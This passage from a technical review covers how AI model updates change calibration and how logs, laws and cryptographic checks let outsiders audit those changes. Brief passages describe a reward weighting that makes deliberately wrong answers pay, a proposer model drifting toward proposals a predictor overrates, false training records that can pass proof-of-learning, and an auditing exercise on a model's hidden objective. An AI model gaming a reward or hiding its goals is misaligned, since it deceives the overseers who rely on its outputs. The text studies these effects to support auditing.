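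Even RLCR can favour deliberately wrong answers if the engineer changes the weights in its reward. With the Brier penalty doubled, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right gets an expected reward of 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0. The wrong answer does better whenever the model's chance of being right is below 50%. Accuracy and ECE would then fall together in the log, which looks like an unavoidable trade-off between accuracy and calibration. An analyst could trace the drop in accuracy to the doubled penalty only if the log included the reward formula with its weights and the answers to individual questions.

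## Models that keep being updated after release

Developers often keep training a model after release to teach it new tasks or newer facts. Other parts of the product may depend on the model's confidence, such as a rule that sends uncertain cases to a person. Engineers usually tune such a rule to the version then in use, so a later update can make the rule work poorly even if the model's answers are as good as before.

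### Prediction sets and coverage

Conformal prediction makes this kind of failure easy to measure. The system gives a set of possible answers instead of a single answer with a confidence, and the set should contain the right answer in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set actually contains it.

For a task with a fixed list of labels, an engineer can build the sets from one probability threshold. The engineer takes 200 labelled examples that the model never trained on and notes the probability the model gives each correct label. The engineer uses the 20th lowest of these as the threshold, and the set for a new case contains every label with at least that probability. If the threshold is 0.12 and the model gives a patient 0.70 for pneumonia, 0.22 for bronchitis and 0.08 for asthma, the set is pneumonia and bronchitis.

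If the new case comes from the same source as the 200 examples, its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking. The set excludes that label only if it ranks in the bottom 20, so coverage is at least 181/201, or just over 90%. For $n$ examples and a target of $1-\alpha$, the threshold is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th highest probability. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, although a poor model produces larger sets.

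It requires the same model to produce all 201 probabilities. Suppose that in 70 of 100 cases the right label is the model's first choice, in 20 it is the second choice with a probability of 0.22, and in 10 it falls below the threshold. Coverage is 90%. An update then makes the model more confident, which lowers those second choices to 0.05 without changing the order of the labels. Accuracy is still 70%, but coverage at the old threshold falls to 70%.

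### What repeated fine-tuning does to coverage

In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) looked for this effect in five language models from the Pythia, Llama-3 and Mistral families, with 410 million to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on eight sequences of tasks, such as a series of sentence-comparison tests or a move from general questions to legal ones. The target coverage was 90%. They left one sequence out of the main figures because it ended in programming, which has no fixed list of answers.

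Over the other seven sequences, coverage at the old thresholds fell by an average of 20.6 percentage points. The paper gives an average ratio of coverage loss to accuracy loss of 3.4, but the individual results in its table imply about 3.7. The ratio was higher for the larger models. Llama-3 8B lost 24.6 points of coverage and 4.0 of accuracy, compared with 20.7 and 8.1 for the smallest Pythia model. Shihab and colleagues suggest that larger models give more extreme probabilities, so a small update can move many labels across a threshold without changing the top choice.

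In the most striking case, coverage for Llama-3 8B (the share of prediction sets that contained the right answer) fell from 0.92 to 0.61, while accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value. At 0.61, the right answer was missing from about four sets in ten, rather than the one in ten a user might have expected.

In the one run the paper describes in detail, Pythia-1.4B learned six language tasks in turn: SST-2 (is a film review positive?), MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?), CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?), MNLI (does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither?), QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) and RTE (does one sentence follow from another?). The table shows coverage after training on each task, using the thresholds set before the first.

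| | Start | SST-2 | MRPC | CoLA | MNLI | QNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of six tests | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| MNLI only | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Training on film reviews cut coverage on MNLI by 53 points but changed accuracy by only two. MNLI has three possible answers, and the model's initial accuracy of 0.30 was about chance. It had almost no skill to lose, so we can conclude very little from its stable accuracy. The model also started no better than chance on QNLI and RTE, which have two possible answers, with accuracies of 0.39 and 0.49.

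The fall in coverage on MNLI still suggests that the model had become much more confident about a task it couldn't do. A model that is guessing needs nearly all three labels in its sets to reach 87% coverage. Coverage of 34% is about what a single guess would achieve, so the sets had probably shrunk to one label.

The table also shows why an analyst needs every checkpoint. Mean coverage fell, recovered, fell again and ended slightly above its starting value, so an analyst comparing only the first and last versions would have missed both drops. The slight gain is hard to reconcile with the paper's main results, which list a 15-point loss for the same model at the end of the same sequence, averaged over three runs. The paper also reports 10,000 training examples for every task, but the public RTE training set has only about 2,500. The direction of the effect is plausible, and the invented example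 above shows how it can arise, but its size needs confirmation.

### Separating the model's part from the data's part

Coverage can fall because the model changed or because the task's data changed. Let $C_{i,j}$ be the coverage of model $i$ on data from period $j$, always with the first threshold. Shihab and colleagues separate the two causes by scoring the new model on the old data:

$$C_{1,1}-C_{k,k}=\underbrace{(C_{1,1}-C_{k,1})}_{\text{change in the model}}+\underbrace{(C_{k,1}-C_{k,k})}_{\text{change in the data}}$$

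They then prove an upper limit for each part. The first limit depends on how far the model's parameters have moved, and the second on how much the two datasets differ.

Suppose the old model had 90% coverage on the old data, and the new model has 75% on the old data and 70% on the new data. The model then accounts for 15 of the 20 points lost and the data for 5. An analyst could also score the old model on the new data. If its coverage there were 88%, the data would account for 2 points and the model for 18. The two splits differ when an update lowers coverage more on one dataset than on the other, so it is best to report both. The second split needs a saved copy of the old model, as the mortgage study needed its frozen versions.

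Each task in the experiments kept the same test data throughout, so the whole loss of coverage came from changes in the model. To see what kind of change mattered, Shihab and colleagues compared the distributions of scores before and after each step of the Pythia-1.4B run, where a score is the negative log of the probability the model gave the correct label. They measured change by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distribution curves. This distance explained 89% of the variance in coverage change, while the change in accuracy explained 18%.

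Much of that contrast follows from how the measures are defined. Coverage is the height of the cumulative curve at the threshold, and the distance is the largest change in height anywhere on the curve, so coverage can never change by more than the distance. Accuracy also had little room to fall on the tests where the model was guessing. The figures come from one model on one sequence, but they support the explanation that fine-tuning changed the probabilities more than the answers. An engineer can't use the distance as an early warning because calculating it requires the correct labels.

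### Refitting the threshold

The repair is to keep 200 labelled examples for each task, never train on them, and use them to refit that task's threshold after every update. This cut the average loss of coverage over the seven sequences from 20.6 points to about 1.5. The table compares this repair with simpler ones for Llama-3 8B on the hardest sequence, which mixed several kinds of change.

| Method | Coverage loss, points |
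|---|---|
| Keep the old thresholds | 33.1 |
| Refit one threshold on the newest task | 12.8 |
| Fit a temperature for each task | 11.4 |
| Refit one threshold on all tasks together | 5.6 |
| Refit a threshold for each task, 200 examples | 1.8 |
| Refit a threshold for each task, 1,000 fresh examples | 1.1 |

Using one threshold for all tasks guarantees coverage only on average across them. If two equally common tasks had coverage of 98% and 82%, together they would meet a 90% target, but users of the second would see misses 18% of the time instead of the promised 10%.

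The remaining 1.8 points are about what chance would produce. The 90% guarantee is an average over all possible samples of 200 examples, and the true coverage varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. In the paper's tests, the loss was 4.8 points with 50 examples and 0.6 with 1,000.

Methods that protect accuracy did not protect coverage. Shihab and colleagues tried ten techniques for stopping a model from forgetting old tasks. The best of them, which mixes a few old training examples into each new task, lost only 1.7 points of accuracy but 22.8 of coverage. (The same comparison lists an accuracy loss of 1.9 for threshold refitting, while the main results give 8. Refitting doesn't change any answers, so the larger figure is the believable one.)

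Image classifiers also seem to need a separate correction for each task. Serra and Buettner (2025), in *DATS*, trained classifiers on new classes in stages and found them more confident on the newest classes than on older ones. The best temperature varied from task to task, and existing methods that fit a single temperature sometimes made calibration much worse on particular tasks. A deployed system may not know which task an input belongs to, so DATS estimates this from how closely the inputs resemble stored examples of each class, and sets the temperature accordingly. The log then has to include the temperature or threshold behind each prediction, because the model version alone no longer determines it.

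Refitting can also hide damage from an update. If the model gets worse at a task, a new threshold restores 90% coverage by putting more labels in each set, so the coverage logged after refitting stays flat while the sets become less useful. In the Pythia run, coverage on MNLI ended at 1.00, which a system can always achieve by listing every label. The engineer should therefore log the average set size and the coverage at the old threshold, as well as the new threshold and the examples used to fit it.

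Refitting on the stored examples corrects for changes in the model, but if users' questions have changed, last year's examples no longer represent them and the guarantee does not hold.

### Does confidence follow what the model has learned?

A threshold is a single number, and 200 examples are enough to refit it. Some products instead use a trained confidence estimator, which is harder to refit. Wang and colleagues, whose study of pretraining checkpoints came up earlier, ask whether such an estimator still works after the model has learned new facts and lost old ones. They call this property persistent calibration.

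Researchers used early pretraining checkpoints to train a small add-on that makes a model rate its confidence from 0 to 9, then tested it on later checkpoints. For comparison, they trained another add-on on the later checkpoints, which would not be possible before those checkpoints exist. A third method needs no training and adds up the probabilities that the model gives to different wordings of its answer.

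A confidence method can score well on a full set of questions even if it ignores the model it is supposed to assess. Wang and colleagues took an early checkpoint's confidence in its own answers and assigned it, unchanged, to later checkpoints' answers to the same questions. On the quiz dataset TriviaQA, this method still had an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.85. On a contrast set, which contains only the questions that exactly one of two checkpoints got right, its AUROC was 0.5, the same as guessing.

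Selecting questions by their results also distorts calibration. Suppose two checkpoints each have an independent 80% chance of being right on every question, and both correctly report 0.8. The first is right and the second wrong on 16% of questions, and the reverse happens on another 16%. Within the contrast set, each checkpoint is therefore right half the time, and an honest 0.8 looks overconfident. Wang and colleagues correct for this by converting the two confidences $p_1$ and $p_2$ into the probability that the first checkpoint is the one that was right:

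$$p_1'=\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)}$$

The formula turns two confidences of 0.8 into 0.5 each, and confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 into 0.86 and 0.14. It assumes that the two checkpoints' successes are independent given their confidences. This isn't strictly true of two versions of one model, but a correction fitted to the data gave similar results.

The table shows the AUROCs for the model Marin 8B on *Jeopardy!* questions.

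| Source of confidence | All questions | Contrast set |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.886 | 0.760 |
| Add-on trained on earlier checkpoints | 0.834 | 0.759 |
| Add-on trained on the later checkpoints | 0.890 | 0.825 |

Across all questions taken together, the answer's probability did practically as well as the add-on with access to the later checkpoints. It did clearly worse on the contrast set, so it responded less to what the model had gained or lost.

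These figures measure ranking rather than calibration, but a well-calibrated model can still have the same problem. When Wang and colleagues recalibrated the answer probabilities, ECE on all questions became negligible, but AUROC on the contrast set did not improve. A log could show an ECE near zero at every checkpoint without revealing that confidence tracked question difficulty more than the model's knowledge.

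An estimator that works on one checkpoint may not work on another. For Olmo 3 7B, add-ons trained at 10% and 100% of pretraining did about equally well on the final model, with AUROCs of 0.870 and 0.885 respectively, but on the early checkpoint they scored 0.860 and 0.671. Transfer to later checkpoints, which is what updates require, worked much better than transfer to earlier ones. Training one add-on on several checkpoints also helped. The add-ons trained on the later checkpoints lost most of their advantage on biomedical questions, so a change of subject may matter as much as a change of model.

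Accuracy alone doesn't determine the size of a contrast set. If a model gains $g$ correct answers between two checkpoints and loses $l$, the contrast set contains $g+l$ questions, but accuracy on $N$ questions changes by $(g-l)/N$. Between 40% and 50% of pretraining, the accuracy of Olmo 3 7B on 4,998 *Jeopardy!* questions rose from 72.1% to 73.6%, a net gain of 74 correct answers. That gain could have come from 74 gained and none lost, or from about 1,390 gained and 1,320 lost. The model actually gained 406 and lost 332.

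Only a log of every question shows this, and for 5,000 questions and seven checkpoints the log needs just 35,000 rows. Some of the 738 changes probably come from near-ties between two answers rather than real learning or forgetting, and the stored confidences help identify these cases.

### Confidence copied from a better-informed teacher

Some updates teach overconfidence directly. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer, and training moves its probability for each token towards that of a teacher model. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies versions in which the same model is both student and teacher, but the teacher is also given extra help, such as a correct solution. With the solution, the teacher is nearly always right and states a confidence near 1. If the student would get a question right 60% of the time and learns to state the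 teacher's 0.98, it is overconfident by 0.38.

The proposed remedy, CaOPD, has the student try each question eight times. CaOPD then replaces the stated confidence with the share of correct attempts, both in the student's response and in the example that the teacher sees. The student still learns its reasoning from the teacher but learns what confidence to state from its own results.

Qwen3-8B was trained first on using software tools and then on chemistry questions, to imitate a series of updates. The table gives results on chemistry.

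| Training | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9% | 0.90 | 0.587 |
| Distillation, chemistry only | 49.1% | 0.97 | 0.486 |
| Distillation, tools then chemistry | 46.2% | 0.97 | 0.513 |
| CaOPD, chemistry only | 50.0% | 0.38 | 0.266 |
| CaOPD, tools then chemistry | 48.6% | 0.44 | 0.126 |

After training on tool use and then chemistry, the model trained with ordinary distillation had an ECE of 0.513 and the one trained with CaOPD had 0.126, at similar accuracy. Zhang and colleagues describe the first figure as "calibration forgetting", but their other results don't support that name. The model was even worse calibrated before any training, and training on tool use first raised the ECE by only 0.027 compared with training on chemistry alone. They also tested the model on chemistry, the newest task. To find forgetting, they would have had to retest it on the tool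 tasks after the chemistry training.

CaOPD's advantage is much clearer, as it turned an overconfidence of 0.51 into an underconfidence of 0.05. Judging by the accuracies, the test appears to have had 210 questions. With that many questions in ten equally filled bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.09 from chance alone, so CaOPD's ECE of 0.126 is a good result. CaOPD helped less when the stages were in the opposite order and the test was on tool use, lowering ECE from 0.352 to 0.253.

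The paper also concludes that distillation makes overconfidence worse, but its figures show the same pattern as the reinforcement learning runs in the previous section. Mean confidence rose in all eight comparisons with the untrained models, but accuracy rose more, which narrowed the gap between them. A log that begins after the first update would not show this, so the engineer should score the model before any training and retest it on every earlier task after each stage.

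### A fixed predictor and a changing system

Calibration can also fail when the predictor stays the same but the system it judges changes. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B to propose better training recipes for other language models. Testing one proposal can take 45 hours of processor time, and reinforcement learning needs tens of thousands of proposals. The researchers therefore had another model, GPT-6-sol, predict how much each proposal would help from records of past experiments in its prompt, and used the predictions as rewards.

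In one version, the predictor kept the same 100 records throughout. In the other, called LM2LM, the researchers paused from time to time to run some of the highest-rated new proposals and add the real results to the records. They compared predicted and real rewards on a scale adjusted to each task.

At step 96 of training, the predictor was too optimistic by about 2.0 with fixed records, compared with 0.85 with refreshed ones. With fixed records, it also went from putting 72% of pairs of proposals in the right order at step 16 to 37% at step 128, which is worse than guessing. With refreshed records, it ordered 61% of pairs correctly at step 128.

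The two versions had trained different proposers by then, so the comparison mixes the effect of the records with the effect of the proposers. Lin and colleagues therefore scored the same LM2LM proposals from step 96 with both sets of records. The old records put 46% of pairs in the right order and the refreshed ones 61%, so the records themselves made a difference.

One proposal, to change the amount of text in each training step for a small model called NanoChat, shows how the error grew. The predictor gave the proposal a reward of 0.7 to 1.25, but its real value was about −1.46. With fixed records, this kind of proposal rose from about 30% of the NanoChat proposals to 79% by step 64. LM2LM ran seven such proposals, and five made the model worse. The predictor then lowered the reward to −1.66, and the share fell to 8%.

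Selection can make even an unbiased predictor look optimistic. If eight proposals are equally good and the prediction errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the highest rating will be too high by 1.4 on average. Reinforcement learning repeats this selection at every step and shifts the proposer towards whatever the predictor overrates.

The same effect can mislead an analyst. Lin and colleagues refreshed the records by running some of the highest-rated proposals, so a reward gap calculated from those runs alone would probably be too large. They measured the gap on a separate sample of 60 test situations, running all four proposals for each. A log should therefore state why each case has a real outcome, and an engineer who checks the cases that a model rates highly should also check some at random. The log should also name the predictor's version, since a company that hosts the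 model may change it without notice.

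## Rules on logging and ways to check that a log is true

The company that updates a model usually holds the only full record of its updates. Anyone else who wants to explain a change in the model's confidence needs that record to exist and be true. Laws and standards mostly deal with whether it exists. Checking whether it is true requires technical methods, some of which outsiders can use without the company's help.

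### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

In the European Commission's text of the EU AI Act, *Article 12* requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify when a system may become a risk or undergo a "substantial modification", and must help the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it, to monitor it after release. Only remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, has a list of minimum fields: the times of each use, the reference database, the inputs that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

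Article 12 does not mention calibration, confidence or parameter updates. Nor do Article 15, on accuracy, and Article 19, on keeping logs, in the law firm Osborne Clarke's consolidated version of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 15 requires providers to declare their system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, so a provider could publish an ECE but doesn't have to. It also requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to limit feedback loops in which biased outputs affect later inputs.

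The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, interprets Article 12 broadly, linking it to a log of individual predictions, drift detection, and identifiers that trace a model back to its training run and data. A provider who followed the guide would have much of what a calibration audit needs, but a log containing much less might also satisfy the article.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. *Article 26* in the European Commission's text sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the period.

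Six months is too short for many calibration studies. The lung transplant model described earlier predicted death within a year, so a hospital that deleted its forecasts after six months could not compare them with the one-year outcomes. Xu's slope monitor also typically needed years of simulated data to detect a large fall in slope. The words "appropriate to the intended purpose" may well require longer retention in such cases, but the Act gives no figure. Article 18 requires providers to keep the technical documentation for ten years after release, so a description of the model may be kept longer than the predictions needed to check it.

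None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, left Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged but postponed them:

| Systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

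Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment doesn't specify whether routine retraining counts as a significant change in design. If it doesn't, a provider could release a system before the deadline and retrain it for years without any duty to log.

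### Draft standards for log formats

The Act leaves the technical details to standards. A system that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to comply with the rules the standard covers.

ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging in AI systems. It covers common capabilities and requirements for logging events, and a model for organising the information, according to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. National standards bodies voted on a draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), between 18 November 2025 and 10 February 2026, according to its cover. The European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, covers transparency and human oversight as well as logging.

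Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June 2026 that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had become a final draft and that the European one had reached the enquiry stage, when national bodies can still ask for changes, so neither was finished. StandICT.eu's undated entry also lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft. The European Union says it postponed the high-risk rules partly because standards were late.

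A shared format would make it easier to combine logs from a provider and its customers, but their calibration figures would be comparable only if they also used the same probe set and bin rule.

### Drift, missing outcomes and scattered logs

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collected views on monitoring from three workshops in 2025 and from 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) presents the results. The workshops drew about 200 outside experts, plus specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The report documents the problems they described but doesn't measure how common or severe those problems are.

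Participants had trouble detecting drift and deciding which baseline to measure it against. One asked how monitoring for drift should work when monitoring leads quickly to interventions. For example, if a system recalibrates itself after every alarm, its recorded calibration may look stable because each drift is corrected early. The evidence of drift is then in the number and size of the corrections.

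Participants also lacked reliable correct answers to check outputs against. One paper in the review notes that these answers are often late, expensive or unavailable.

A third problem is that the records of one system are often spread over many machines. Suppose a company updates its servers one by one over six hours, and the prediction log contains the time but not the model version. An analyst can't tell which version made a given prediction during that period. If the outcomes are in a customer's database under different case numbers, the analyst can't match them to the predictions either. Keeping more records would help only if they shared identifiers.

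### Plans for updates approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure specifically for updates. A manufacturer applying to sell a medical device that contains AI can include a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again each time.

Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The protocol covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the release of updates. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan may have to submit a new application.

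An auditor can later check the updates against the plan's criteria, which the manufacturer chose before seeing the results. How well these criteria protect calibration depends on the metric. A plan that required only that the Brier score not get worse would have allowed the quarterly refits that ruined the lung transplant model's calibration slope.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act similarly requires the instructions for a high-risk system to list any changes the provider planned at the time of the first conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. For systems that keep learning, Article 43 does not count these planned changes as substantial modifications. The part of Article 12 that comes closest to covering updates may therefore miss routine retraining, the most common kind of update.

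### Testing a provider's version history from outside

Providers serve language models to customers at internet addresses called endpoints, each for a particular model. Many offer endpoints with a fixed version name and imply that the model behind it will not change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a cheap way to test whether the model has changed.

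The method sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. Some endpoints also return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. The tester repeats the request to collect one sample, collects another sample later, and calculates the average log probability $\bar a_i$ of each token $i$ in both. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference over all $n$ tokens that appeared:

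$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\bigr|$$

If a token is missing from one reply, the method uses the lowest log probability in that reply, because the missing value can't be higher.

$S$ is rarely zero even if the model stays the same. Servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly alter the calculation. Successive requests may also go to different processors. A permutation test estimates how large $S$ could be from such variation alone. It pools the two samples and splits them at random many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an $S$ at least as large as the observed one.

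Suppose one token has log probabilities of −1.02, −1.00 and −0.98 in the first sample and −1.12, −1.10 and −1.08 in the second. The averages differ by 0.10. There are 20 ways to divide six values into two groups of three, and only the real division and the same division with the groups swapped give a difference this large, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With ten requests in each sample, there are 184,756 divisions, and the p-value can be as low as about 0.00001.

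Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using 58 altered versions of each. They altered the models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding noise. The table compares the method with two others. AUROC measures how well each method separates altered models from unaltered ones, and the cost is for a year of hourly requests to one endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices.

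| Method | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Answers to 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Sampled text from 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals of the first two methods overlap, so the methods differ much more clearly in cost than in overall accuracy. The $0.14 pays for one request an hour, so a sample of ten takes ten hours to collect.

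The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one example. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters, was harder to detect. In one model, the first LoRA step changed the weights about 1/3,000 as much as the first ordinary step.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. An hourly test at the 5% level would average 438 false alarms per endpoint each year, so they replaced the permutation test with a stricter rule. The rule compared neighbouring windows of 24 requests and raised an alarm only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An $S$ of 1.0 means that token probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. A single fine-tuning step would probably not have triggered this rule, so the sensitivity measured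 in the laboratory does not apply to the commercial results.

The rule found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 involved models whose weights are public, although customers might expect such models to be especially stable. Nobody confirmed what had happened. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply. The other two declined to give details, although one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

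An outsider can compare the dates of such alarms with the provider's published version history:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Update listed** | The two records agree | The update was too small to detect, did not affect the first token, or never happened |
| **No update listed** | The provider left out an update, or changed its software or hardware | The two records agree, but small changes may be missing from both |

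The method detects change but does not measure calibration, because the prompt "x" has no right answer. When the method detects a change, calibration may have improved, worsened or stayed the same. New processors, different server software or edits to the hidden instructions that precede each conversation can also shift the probabilities, even if the model's parameters stay the same. On one endpoint, the text of the tokens changed while the probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in how the system splits text into tokens.

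An alarm is therefore a reason to run a labelled probe set and compare the results with those from before the change. The old version may no longer be available by then, so an outsider needs to have been running the probe set regularly.

Many endpoints don't allow this monitoring. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, only 23% of working endpoints returned log probabilities. Providers can also restrict access later. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own service. A provider that recognised the monitoring requests could treat them differently from ordinary ones.

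### Hash chains and signed checkpoints

A provider can make its own log harder to falsify with a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short, fixed-length fingerprint. Changing a single character gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same one. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each record includes the previous fingerprint:

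$$h_i=H(h_{i-1}\,\|\,r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the new record, $H$ is the hash function and the bars mean the two pieces of data are joined. If someone later edits, deletes or reorders an old record, every fingerprint from that point on changes.

The provider could still rewrite the whole chain. To prevent this, it has to give outsiders the latest fingerprint regularly, for example by publishing it every day. Auditors can then check that the log they receive matches the published fingerprints. Changes made before publication remain undetectable, so daily publication leaves up to a day for tampering.

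A hash chain shows that records have not changed since publication, but not that they were true when they were logged. It will show if a provider deletes wrong answers after publication, but not if the provider never logged them.

The provider can reduce this problem by entering each forecast in the chain before anyone knows the outcome. It then can't use the results to choose which forecasts to log, and outsiders can see if a forecast has no recorded outcome. They also have evidence that the forecasts came before the outcomes, as Dawid's approach requires.

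A provider can apply the same idea to the model by signing its checkpoints. It computes a fingerprint of the parameter file and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the secret key approved that exact file. An independent time stamp also proves that the file existed by a certain date, so the provider can't later pass off a better-calibrated model as the one it signed.

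The signature does not prove how the provider trained the model or whether customers receive answers from it. Cryptographic proofs can link an answer to a particular model, but Chauvin and colleagues note that one such method takes several minutes per proof for a 13-billion-parameter model. TOPLOC, a faster method, compares compact fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, but it also needs the provider's cooperation.

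### Proof-of-learning and the limits of exact repetition

Hengrui Jia, Mohammad Yaghini and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning in 2021 as a way to check how a model was trained. During training, the provider saves checkpoints at intervals, along with the data order, the settings and fingerprints of the training examples. A verifier later picks some of the intervals and repeats the training steps in each, starting from the checkpoint at its beginning. If the result is close enough to the next saved checkpoint, that part of the record passes.

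A passed check is evidence that the recorded data and settings could have produced the recorded update. It does not prove that the provider used only those data, because different examples can lead to nearly the same parameters. Researchers have also shown that false training records can sometimes pass. The method is therefore better at finding mistakes in an honest provider's records than at ruling out deliberate fraud.

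Random checks can also miss false records. If 10 of 1,000 intervals have false records and the verifier repeats 20 intervals chosen at random, it has only an 18% chance of including at least one false record. An auditor investigating a change in calibration should start with the intervals around the estimated date of the change.

The verifier has to accept approximate matches because training is often nondeterministic, meaning that the same steps can give slightly different parameters each time. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary between runs and types of hardware. Each rounding difference slightly alters the next update, and the differences can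 grow over thousands of steps.

A run can be repeated exactly under controlled conditions, as Speck and Shepard showed with identical GPT-2 runs. But an outside verifier may not have the same processors and software, and repeating a large model's run would also take a great deal of computing power.

The tolerance for rounding differences can hide small updates. Chauvin and colleagues reported that one step of ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights of a small Qwen model by a distance of only 0.000013. If the tolerance were larger than that, a record with such a step added or left out would still pass the check.

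An auditor can often verify a calibration history without repeating any training, by scoring each signed checkpoint on the probe set and comparing the results with the logged confidences and answers. Rounding can still cause tiny differences, but they don't build up over thousands of updates as they can when training is repeated. The auditor should also use a second probe set that the provider has never seen, since the provider could have trained on the first one. These checks confirm when calibration changed, so the auditor needs to repeat training only to investigate why.

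### Privacy, trade secrets and access for auditors

The most useful log for an auditor would include every question, answer, outcome and model version, but it may also contain medical details, private conversations and information about how the provider trains its models. Rao and colleagues cite work on how privacy law and promises to business customers can prevent companies from sharing activity logs. Removing names may not be enough to protect people's privacy, because the times and details of their activity can still identify them.

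To check calibration by calculating ECE or the Brier score for each version, an auditor needs only the confidence, the outcome and the version number for each forecast. Finding out which patients or questions caused a change requires more data. Replacing exact times with dates protects users better, but it prevents the auditor from dating a change to the hour or checking the order of forecasts within a day.

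An average over all patients can hide worsening calibration in one group, as the veterans' surgery study showed, so checking for this can require records of race and health. The amended Act lets providers and deployers use such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary and under strict conditions. One condition bars other parties from receiving or accessing the data, which seems to rule out giving them to an outside auditor. The provider could instead run the auditor's code on its own computers and release only the totals for each group. The auditor would then need some assurance that the code had run on the complete data, which could come from checking the input against published fingerprints.

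Hash chains can help a provider disclose one record while keeping the others secret. If the provider arranges the fingerprints in a tree, with each one combining the two below it, it can prove that a record belongs to a log of a million entries by revealing that record and about 20 fingerprints. Each fingerprint should include a random number, because otherwise someone could guess a short record, such as a patient number and a yes-or-no outcome, and check the guess against the fingerprint.

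datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* treats the Act's six-month minimum as a baseline for how long to keep logs. Data protection law can also require a company to delete personal data. With a hash chain, the company can delete a record and its random number but keep the fingerprint, so auditors can still verify the rest of the chain.

Trade secrecy also gives providers a reason to withhold log probabilities, the data that make cheap monitoring by outsiders possible. Chauvin and colleagues note that researchers have used log probabilities to recover hidden prompts and details of a model's design.

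Under Article 21 of the AI Act, authorities can obtain a provider's logs by making a reasoned request, and they must keep the information confidential. The July 2026 amendment gives stronger powers to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Office can order a company to give access to its system, explain it and retain relevant data. It can also inspect the company's premises and appoint independent auditors. These powers mainly cover systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and systems that belong to very large online platforms or search engines. An order to retain data could preserve logs beyond six months if it comes before the company deletes them.

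These provisions give access to authorities and the experts they appoint, but not to customers or independent researchers. Even appointed auditors may need more than the logs. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. An auditor with only confidences and outcomes can verify that calibration changed, but needs access to the training examples to trace the change to particular ones.

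## A log design and a worked audit

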